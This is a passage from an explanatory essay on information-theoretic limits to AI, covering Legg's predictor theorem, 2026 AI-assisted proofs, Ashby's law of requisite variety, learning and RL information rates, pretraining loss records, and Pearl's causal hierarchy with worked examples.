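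Legg then showed that we can't prove mathematically that a very powerful predictor works. Suppose a program searches a trustworthy formal system for a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence of up to a million bits, and prints the first predictor for which it finds one. If the program is 5,020 bits long, including the bits that specify the number one million, the predictor it prints has a complexity of at most about 5,020 bits. But such a predictor must have a complexity of nearly a million bits, so the system contains no such proof. Predictors this powerful exist, but the system can't prove that any particular one is this powerful.

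These results apply to every predictor that is a fixed program, including a trained model that no longer changes. Solomonoff's ideal method, on which AIXI is based, avoids them only because no program can carry it out. They would also apply to a human brain if a program could reproduce its predictions.

The first limit is not very demanding. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can contain up to 16 trillion bits, so the theorem allows it to be very powerful. A predictor barely more complex than the minimum can learn every sequence up to the chosen complexity, but this takes too much time because it has to run an enormous number of programs before each prediction. The second limit prevents a complete proof of a predictor's power, so people have to rely on tests, as they do when they judge one another.

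### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a fair test of the rearranging argument, because a model has no published solution to copy and a computer can check a proof. AI systems have now solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a $1 million Millennium Prize was offered for settling whether their solutions always stay well behaved. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they don't. The proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when an outside force acts on it. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version of the problem requires this force to be "smooth", so nobody could win by choosing an awkward one. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026),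 about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 100 years of work by one agent.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. It is equivalent to a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of these zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

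On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, confirming that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

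These successes are part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

### Why rearranging doesn't exclude discovery

People who say that AI only rearranges its data could mean that everything it produces is built from ideas and symbols in those data. This may be true of most proofs, including human ones. Suppose that a library contains 10,000 known results and a proof uses 20 of them in the right order. There are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ ways to choose them, and almost all are useless. Finding one that works is a discovery, even though every part was already in the library.

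The mathematician Roman Sauer describes a real case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Two solutions in the batch that OpenAI released in October 2026 used a trick from his earlier work that replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The trick was already in the literature, but the model applied it in new ways to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

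The argument could instead mean that AI can produce only results that someone has already found. The new proofs show that this is false. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the October papers contain "clever new ideas" that human mathematicians could use to prove further results.

A defender might give the credit to people. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof over several months, although *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) notes that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This reply is weaker for the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that most of them came from a single prompt.

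Most of the October results are not counterexamples, which is evidence against another reply, that computers are merely good at trying examples until one disproves a conjecture. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent. djbinder similarly found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

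None of this violates a theorem about information. The Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, so its conditional entropy given those axioms was zero before anyone proved it. Kolmogorov complexity was no obstacle either. A short program could list every possible Lean proof in order and stop at the first one that proves the hypothesis, so at least one proof has a very short description. The program would be useless in practice because there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of just 1,000 characters using 100 symbols, so Claude and Alpöge had to find a proof without going through every possibility.

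Chaitin's theorem doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis or the Navier–Stokes problem because neither is about whether a particular string has high complexity. Legg's theorem doesn't apply either, because a system can prove a hard theorem without being able to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity, and without anyone having proved how powerful it is.

The new results do show how much AI systems depend on earlier work. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model without access to this work would have had to work out far more itself.

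Success on open mathematical problems also depends heavily on the amount of search. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent. No laboratory experiment would settle the others, and neither Chaitin's theorem nor Legg's predicts which of them a system would solve with a larger budget.

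## Counting the bits that learning and control require

Solving an open mathematical problem requires more search rather than more facts. Many other tasks do require more facts, and the claim that a system "needs more information" can be tested once someone quantifies it. Dividing the number of bits the task requires by the number each observation supplies gives the smallest number of observations that could be enough.

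### Ashby's rule for choosing well

Ross Ashby, who raised an early version of Walton's combinatorial problem, argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that making an appropriate choice, other than by luck, requires a matching amount of information. Suppose a safe has 20 switches, each up or down, and only one setting opens it. The switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, so picking the right one takes 20 bits. A note that gives the positions of ten switches supplies 10 bits and raises the chance of opening the safe on the first try from 1 in 1,048,576 to 1 in 1,024.

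The number of bits needed doesn't determine the number of attempts. If the safe gives no sign until every switch is right, a burglar who works through the settings needs about 524,000 attempts on average to get the required 20 bits, and the first attempt supplies only about 0.00002 bits. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, the burglar can get the same 20 bits in 20 tests, because each one supplies a full bit.

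In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), Ashby argued that a machine could surpass its designer despite this rule, by trying random variations and keeping the ones that win. The results of those games supply information that the designer never had.

### How much a controller can achieve

Ashby's law of requisite variety applies the same reasoning to control. Imagine a dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, that someone has spun at random. A technician wants to return it to 0, but can turn it back by only 0, 2, 4 or 6 places. Even a technician who can see the dial perfectly will sometimes have to leave it at 1. If each response sends different disturbances to different outcomes, then

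number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Here that gives 8 ÷ 4 = 2. In Ashby's words, "only variety can destroy variety".

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a matching limit for sensors in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They compared controllers that use feedback from a sensor with controllers that act without it:

ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without feedback) + I(X;C)

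ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, and the "without feedback" term is the largest reduction a controller can achieve without feedback. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the sensor reading.

Suppose the technician can now turn the dial by any amount, but sees only a sensor that shows which pair of positions the dial is in (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 or 6–7). The dial starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, and the sensor supplies 2 bits of information. Turning the dial never sends two positions to the same place, so the technician can't reduce the uncertainty at all without the sensor. With it, the technician can remove at most 2 bits, so at least 1 remains. A technician who reads "4–5" and turns the dial back four places reaches this limit, because the dial is then at 0 or 1.

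The result changes if a spring pulls the dial back to 0 from every position. The spring removes all 3 bits of uncertainty without any sensor. A funnel similarly guides marbles from many starting points into the same hole. An argument that an AI could never control something must therefore show both that the AI's sensors are poor and that no available action brings many different states to the same result.

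Some control tasks need little information. Around 2000, several control theorists proved the data-rate theorem, which gives the minimum rate of information needed to stabilize an unstable linear system. If an uncorrected error doubles every second, the controller needs more than 1 bit per second. When a broom is balanced upright on a hand, errors double about every fifth of a second, so balancing it takes roughly 5 bits per second. A cheap webcam supplies millions of bits per second, although a robot still has to extract the useful ones in time.

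### How many examples a learner needs

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, gives a similar minimum for learning. Suppose one of M equally likely hypotheses is true, and a learner may pick the wrong one with probability e. The data must then supply at least

I ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With 2²⁰ hypotheses and an allowed error of 10 percent, the minimum is 20 − 0.469 − 2 = 17.5 bits. A yes-or-no measurement that is wrong about 32 percent of the time supplies roughly 0.1 bits. If no sample supplies more than that, the learner needs at least 176 samples. A simpler version of the formula, which rounds h(e) up to 1, gives 170.

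The minimum number of samples grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. With 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, or about a trillion, the learner needs at least 356 samples, roughly twice the minimum for a million hypotheses. This weakens arguments that AGI is impossible because the world has too many possible states. But Fano's inequality gives only a minimum, and it doesn't account for the time a learner needs to work through the hypotheses.

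A good inductive bias lowers the number of samples a learner needs. If the learner correctly assumes that the answer is among 1,024 of the 2²⁰ hypotheses, the minimum falls to 86 samples. If the assumption is wrong, the learner will never find the answer, however many samples it gets. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no bias helps with every possible task.

The bits that an inductive bias saves have to come from a designer or from earlier learning, because the chance of getting a useful bias at random is negligible. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous AI researcher, illustrates the random case with a network whose starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one. The network would know a great deal without having learned anything, so all of its knowledge would count as inductive bias. People get much of their inductive bias from evolution. The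 human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it can carry at most about 6.2 billion bits of inherited bias, though parents may pass on more in other ways.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the contributions of design and data to language models by combining model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han used small models and fairly easy test questions, but the result still suggests that developers improve learning a great deal by choosing what a model reads. This choice is a selection in Ashby's sense, and it uses information that the developers already have.

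### How much a model can store

A learner also needs enough memory to store what it learns. John Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can store in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could get better at predicting them only by memorising them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number in the network that training adjusts). Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

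At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is less than a quarter of the 16 trillion bits its parameters occupy at 16 bits each. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

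Limited storage is unlikely to prevent AGI. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested models on made-up biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of usable factual knowledge per parameter. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could therefore hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. An AI system can also look up facts that it hasn't stored.

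### What a pass-or-fail reward teaches

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, which supplies information with every token, a word or part of a word. Many then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. If the only reward is a verdict of pass or fail, the most it can supply on average is the entropy of that verdict:

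| Chance of success | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00002 |
| 1 percent | 0.08 |
| 10 percent | 0.47 |
| 50 percent | 1 |
| 90 percent | 0.47 |
| 100 percent | 0 |

In *RL Is Even More Information Inefficient Than You Thought* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this calculation to argue that RL is a very slow way to learn. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives one verdict. If it has a 1 percent chance of answering correctly, seeing the right answer would supply log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is about 80 times as much as the average verdict.

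*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes a similar count and notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, learned from about 5.3 million attempts. At 1 bit each, the verdicts supplied at most two-thirds of a megabyte. The paper concludes that because RL supplies so little information, developers should be able to store what it teaches in a small set of added parameters. In the company's experiments, this worked as well as adjusting the whole model.

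This small amount of information had a large effect. DeepSeek reported that RL raised the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 71 percent. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL.

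Ashby's rule suggests why. Pretraining has already taught the model many ways to approach a problem, and RL has to select the ones that work. Choosing the best of a million approaches takes only about 20 bits, far fewer than it would take to teach the model all the mathematics those approaches use.

The limit of 1 bit per attempt also leaves out what an agent observes along the way. If a program fails and the error message identifies one of 1,000 equally likely lines, the message supplies about 10 bits. With W for the facts to be learned, O for the observations and R for the verdict, the total is

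I(W;O,R) = I(W;O) + I(W;R|O)

The verdict limits only the last term. Common RL methods don't train the model to predict its observations, and much of the information in them may therefore never reach its parameters. Some of it can, because the observations affect which actions the model takes and therefore what training reinforces. A model that solves a mathematics problem without tools receives no such observations, so the 1-bit limit holds for that kind of training.

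Patel's calculation is most worrying for tasks at which the model almost never succeeds. Like the burglar with the silent safe, the model could make hundreds of thousands of attempts before one worked. Developers can start with easier tasks or give credit for each correct step, which is like adding a click to each switch. How much RL's low information rate slows learning therefore depends on how developers design the training, and the low rate doesn't show that RL can't produce AGI.

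### The entropy floor

Pretraining loss is a language model's log-loss, the average number of bits per token needed to encode text using the model's predictions. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) used the predictions of Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters, to compress news articles published after the model's release to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip. However, decompressing the articles also requires the model. A smaller version with 600 million parameters takes up 600 megabytes, so including it brings the total for one megabyte of news to about 4,800 bits per byte.

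Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss splits into two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + excess caused by wrong probabilities

For the earlier coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, a predictor that gives heads an 80 percent chance has an average loss of 0.522 bits. Correcting the probability to 90 percent lowers the loss to 0.469 bits, the entropy of the coin, and no predictor can do better.

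Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated such a floor for text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, their formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the estimated floor. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger, which takes about 100 times as much computing power, reduces the loss to 1.81. This lowers the total by only 6 percent but halves the part above the floor.

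A model's excess loss, the part above the floor, can matter a great deal. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* discusses a forecasting method in which a judge tries to tell a model's writing from a person's. Under its assumptions, halving the excess loss doubles the text the judge needs. An ideal judge who starts with even odds needs 6.6 bits of evidence to be 99 percent sure that a text is human. If the excess loss is 0.05 bits per token, that takes about 133 tokens on average. At 0.025 bits per token, it takes about 265.

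The floor limits only how well any person or model can predict text. It doesn't measure how capable a model near the floor would be. Its value is also uncertain, since Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed Hoffmann's data in 2024 and estimated it at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss to compare progress and agree on safety limits. Pachocki describes training a compressor as the source of the intelligence that other AI methods harness.

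The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss. They use natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026). At about 0.76, models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, or 1.06 bits per token, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

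The loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the record. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded the unreleased model. Under Hoffmann's formula, by contrast, each tenfold increase in model size and data lowers the loss by less than the one before.

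These figures may be unreliable. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with older models, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. That change came in 2024, so it can't explain a sudden acceleration in 2026.

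Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, the fast decline may not last. It can't continue indefinitely in any case. At 0.156 per year, the loss would fall from 0.732 to zero in less than five years, and it can't reach zero because code is never perfectly predictable.

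Anthropic then published its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) emphasises that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so it does not measure much of what makes a finished model capable. Anthropic's losses have also fallen over time, but only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

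OpenAI's record supports Kaplan's point. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models improved greatly through reasoning and other later training. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that AI has reached a limit. No one knows how far the remaining loss of 0.732 is above the floor, either. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges this and suggests that small reductions close to the floor could greatly improve ability.

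### Three frames of a falling apple

Some writers argue that a very intelligent system would need hardly any data. In the 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation of brilliant people who receive a few images from outside their universe, years apart, and work out a great deal about the world the images came from. He adds that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would need no more than three frames to think of general relativity as a possible explanation.

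Counting the raw bits doesn't refute this claim. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain about 22 million, far more than it takes to write down the equations of general relativity. But the claim depends on how much information about gravity the frames contain, and most of their bits describe the apple's colour, the background and the lighting.

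Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second and can locate the apple to the nearest millimetre. An apple dropped at the first frame has fallen 5.4 mm by the second and 21.8 mm by the third. It falls 10.9 mm further in the second interval than in the first, and its acceleration can be calculated from this difference. Rounding errors could change the difference by up to 2 mm, so the frames determine the acceleration only to within about 18 percent. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for this fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, a distance smaller than the width of an atom. The frames therefore contain practically no information about which theory is right.

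Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, not necessarily the leading one. This is trivially true of Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives some weight to every computable theory from the start. But a real machine would have to find general relativity among an enormous number of alternatives that fit the frames equally well.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* develops this objection. It argues that even if the frames contained enough information, a system with no prior knowledge would have to build up the idea of gravity step by step, and could skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. The essay compares this to finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities. The map contains the answer, but checking every route would take longer than the age of the universe.

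The comparison also shows how hard it is to turn this objection into a firm limit. Mathematicians have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points, and proved it is the shortest, using algorithms that rule out huge numbers of routes without checking each one. The essay explicitly leaves open how many steps discovering gravity would take, and it claims to rule out only a superintelligence that learns very quickly from nothing.

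An AGI could start from existing knowledge. The people in Yudkowsky's story already have their own science when the images arrive. A current language model can explain general relativity without seeing an apple, because its training text includes the theory and centuries of measurements. Physics students also learn the theory from books.

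## Checking whether the available data can answer a causal question

A dataset can contain many bits and still be the wrong kind of data for a question. Suppose 40 percent of patients with a serious disease would survive if a hospital gave none of them a certain drug, but only 25 percent would survive if it gave the drug to all of them. The hospital's records of 10,000 patients could still make the drug appear to save lives, with 74 percent of the 2,900 who took it surviving, compared with 32 percent of the 7,100 who didn't.

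The example comes from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021). A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and none of the others do. Without it, 70 percent of the resistant patients and 30 percent of the others survive. Resistance usually causes high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. Most patients who take it are therefore resistant, which is why so many of them survive.

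### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels, which researchers call the causal hierarchy.

| Level | Typical question | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | How likely is Y when we see X? | 74 percent of the patients who took the drug survived |
| Intervention | How likely is Y if we bring about X? | 25 percent would survive if everyone took the drug |
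| Counterfactual | What would Y have been if X had been different? | 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug |

An intervention sets a variable directly instead of leaving it to its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). If X = 1 means taking the drug and Y = 1 means surviving, then P(Y = 1 given X = 1) is 74 percent, while P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) is 25 percent.

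A structural causal model can answer questions at all three levels. It has a rule for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and from background factors. The model also includes the probabilities of those background factors. In the hospital example, the rule for survival uses the drug, resistance and luck. To predict the result of treating everyone, we replace the rule for who takes the drug with one that gives it to everyone, and leave the other rules unchanged.

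A counterfactual takes an extra step, because the background factors have to match what happened. Of the 4,830 untreated patients who died, 105 (about 2 percent) were resistant. If they had taken the drug, their resistance would have been the same and they would have survived.

Usually the hospital has its records but no such model. It then has to check whether the records determine the answer, or whether several models fit the records but give different answers.

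### Two pumps that always run together

Suppose a waterworks has two pumps, X and Y. According to the daily log, both pumps run on half of the days and neither runs on the other half. A control wire might start Y whenever X runs, or start X whenever Y runs.

Both explanations predict exactly the same log, so a million more days of records wouldn't help anyone choose between them. They differ about what would happen if an engineer started X by hand:

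If X starts Y, P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 1

If Y starts X, P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 0.5

Suppose the engineer starts X by hand on ten days and Y runs every time. The chance of this is 1 if X starts Y, and (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 if Y starts X. The ten tests therefore favour the first explanation by 1,024 to 1, and an engineer who began with even odds can now be 99.9 percent sure that X starts Y. A single day with Y off would have ruled out that explanation.

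A timer could also be starting both pumps. Y would then run on about half of the ten days, just as it would if Y started X, so the engineer would also have to start Y by hand to find out which is true. Or the engineer could open the control box and look at the wiring.

### A trial that leaves a question open

Experiments can't answer every causal question either. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide whether each patient gets a treatment (X = 1) and then record whether the patient recovers (Y = 1). Recovery also depends on a hidden factor U, which is 0 for half of the patients and 1 for the rest. Here are two possible rules for recovery:

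| Rule | Patients with U = 0 | Patients with U = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = U | Never recover | Always recover |
| Y = X xor U | Recover only with the treatment | Recover only without the treatment |

"X xor U" equals 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. Under both rules, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, however many patients take part.

If Y = U, a treated patient who didn't recover has U = 0 and would not have recovered without the treatment either. If Y = X xor U, the same patient has U = 1 and would have recovered without it. The treatment therefore prevented the recovery of every treated patient who stayed ill under the second rule, but made no difference to anyone under the first. A court deciding on compensation could not use this trial to tell which rule holds.

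To settle the question, the researchers would need to find a way to measure U as well as X and Y, perhaps with a genetic test. They could then compare treated and untreated patients who have the same value of U, because the two rules predict very different results for that comparison.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that gaps like these are normal. They say a level "collapses" if complete data from the level below would determine every answer at that level. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost all structural causal models, no level collapses.

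"Almost all" here means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse. Exceptions exist for counterfactuals, for instance in some models where the outcome involves no chance. There are none for interventions, because for every model there is another that predicts the same observations but different results for some intervention.

More computing time can't get around the theorem, because the limit comes from missing information. More data of the same kind can't either, because the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the lower-level probabilities. But it guarantees only that the data can't answer some higher-level questions, and many others may be answerable. It also applies only to someone who has the data and makes no further assumptions.

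### What assumptions add

Suppose the researchers at the hospital know that the doctors decided whom to treat by blood pressure and otherwise at random. They can then compare patients with similar blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, who make up 23.75 percent of the total, everyone who took the drug survived. Among the rest, 1.64 percent of those who took it survived. The survival rate if everyone took the drug is the weighted average:

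0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

This answer is correct, and the researchers found it without an experiment. But they had to know how the doctors made their decisions, which isn't in the figures. If the doctors had also noticed some other sign of resistance, the same calculation would give a wrong answer.

Bareinboim (2025) describes a general procedure, called a causal inference engine, for checking whether a set of assumptions and the available data together determine the answer to a causal question. The same check is useful for claims about the limits of AI, because someone who says that an AI can't answer a causal question should be able to specify the question, the assumptions and the data.

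*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) counts the missing information in bits. If a waterworks had one main pump and nine others that each copied another pump, there would be 10⁹ possible arrangements, all with the same log. Identifying the right one takes about 30 bits, and the log provides none of them. A denser example has 21 variables and 100 possible links, each present or absent. A learner that only observes has at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of correctly identifying which links are present.

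Assumptions can remove most of this uncertainty. Emadi shows that a learner can predict the effects of every intervention from observations alone if it knows which variables directly affect which, the background factors are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. If the variables may have hidden common causes, the number of missing bits can grow in proportion to the number of variables, even if the learner knows all the direct links. Emadi built these cases to make the gap as large as possible, and real systems may leave fewer bits unknown.

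### How many experiments are enough

In Emadi's denser example, ten interventions reveal all 100 links. Each intervention switches off one of ten variables, and the observer sees which of ten others respond. But with many copies of the "Y = U or Y = X xor U" example, each copy has one unknown bit that no number of interventions would reveal.

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) work out how many experiments would identify all the causal links among N variables. If researchers can randomise only one variable at a time, they may need N − 1 experiments. If they can randomise any number at once, independently of each other, they never need more than log₂ N + 1, rounded down. For 1,000 variables, this reduces the maximum from 999 experiments to 10.

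For example, researchers can number eight variables from 000 to 111 in binary. They randomise the four variables whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and those whose last digit is 1 in the third. Any two of the numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. If the other responds, the researchers know the direction of the link. If it doesn't, the link might run the other way or not exist, and a fourth round with no intervention can settle which.

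The result assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases the researchers see. Under these assumptions, the number of experiments needed grows so slowly that it is a weak basis for an argument against AGI, although each experiment may need many samples. An AI studying the economy has a more basic problem, because it won't be allowed to randomise half of the variables.

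### The argument from passive data

Language models learn mainly by predicting text they had no part in producing. Since observations don't determine the results of interventions, some critics conclude that these models can learn correlations but can't reason about causes. Walton's premise that machine learning rests on similarity leads to the same worry. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) mentions causal reasoning among the ingredients that earlier critics have called missing, and argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that a system has what general intelligence requires.

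The argument depends on using "passive" both for a learner that doesn't choose any actions and for observational data, which nobody intervened to produce. A trainee who reads the waterworks log is a passive learner, but if the log records that an engineer started X by hand on ten days and Y ran every time, the trainee has the same 1,024-to-1 evidence as the engineer.

The text that language models learn from contains many such records, including drug trials, physics experiments, repair manuals and discussions of which change to a program fixed a bug. It also includes plain causal statements, such as "smoking causes cancer", and the background knowledge that people use to interpret observations. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore doesn't show that a model trained on this text lacks the answer to a causal question. Emadi makes a similar point about tests that give a model a causal diagram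 or a story to reason from. The model then has more than observations, so the impossibility result doesn't directly apply.

If nobody has done an experiment or recorded a useful assumption that bears on a causal question, neither a language model nor a person can answer it from the model's training text, and both would need to intervene. AI agents already do this when they use tools. For example, a coding agent that suspects one line of a program causes a crash can delete the line and run the program again, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

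### Learning to experiment by imitation

A critic might accept all this and still object that a language model only repeats causal facts from its training text, so it wouldn't know how to investigate a system it has never encountered. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this objection, which examined whether an agent could learn how to experiment just by imitating someone else.

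The experiment used small artificial systems with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links each time. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learning agent only learned to predict the expert's actions and never acted itself during training.

In every system the agent saw during training, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The agent then acted for itself in new systems where D was the main influence on E. By experimenting on the variables, it found and used the new link, earning close to the best possible rewards. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simple rules based on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables, five of them irrelevant, it also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, including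 combinations it had never seen.

The agent still had to intervene to learn about a new system. When Lampinen and colleagues let it only observe at that stage, observing wasn't enough. They also found that a language model trained only to predict text could use similar strategies after seeing a few examples with explanations. So passive training can teach a model a method for finding causes, which the model can then use to get information that was missing from its training data.

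The systems were tiny, and the agent had unlimited examples from a perfect expert. Scientists rarely have either advantage. But the claim being tested was that passive training can't teach causal strategies at all, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Imitation has a different weakness when the expert knows something the imitator doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that one, so every opened box in the records of the expert's choices contains a prize.

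A model trained on these records has to choose a box without being told where the prize is. It picks each box half of the time, which is reasonable. But in its training data the choice of box 1 was perfect evidence that the prize was in box 1. If the model treats its own choice the same way, it becomes certain of winning:

P(prize in box 1 given A = 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 given do(A = 1)) = 0.5

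Here A is the box that someone opens. The top line is right for an observer watching the expert, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The bottom line is right for a model that has just guessed, because its choice didn't depend on the prize's location and so carries no information about it. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

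A language model could make the same mistake in writing. Engineers usually write "X starts Y" after checking the wiring. If a model imitating an engineer's report happens to write that sentence, it may continue writing as though someone had checked.

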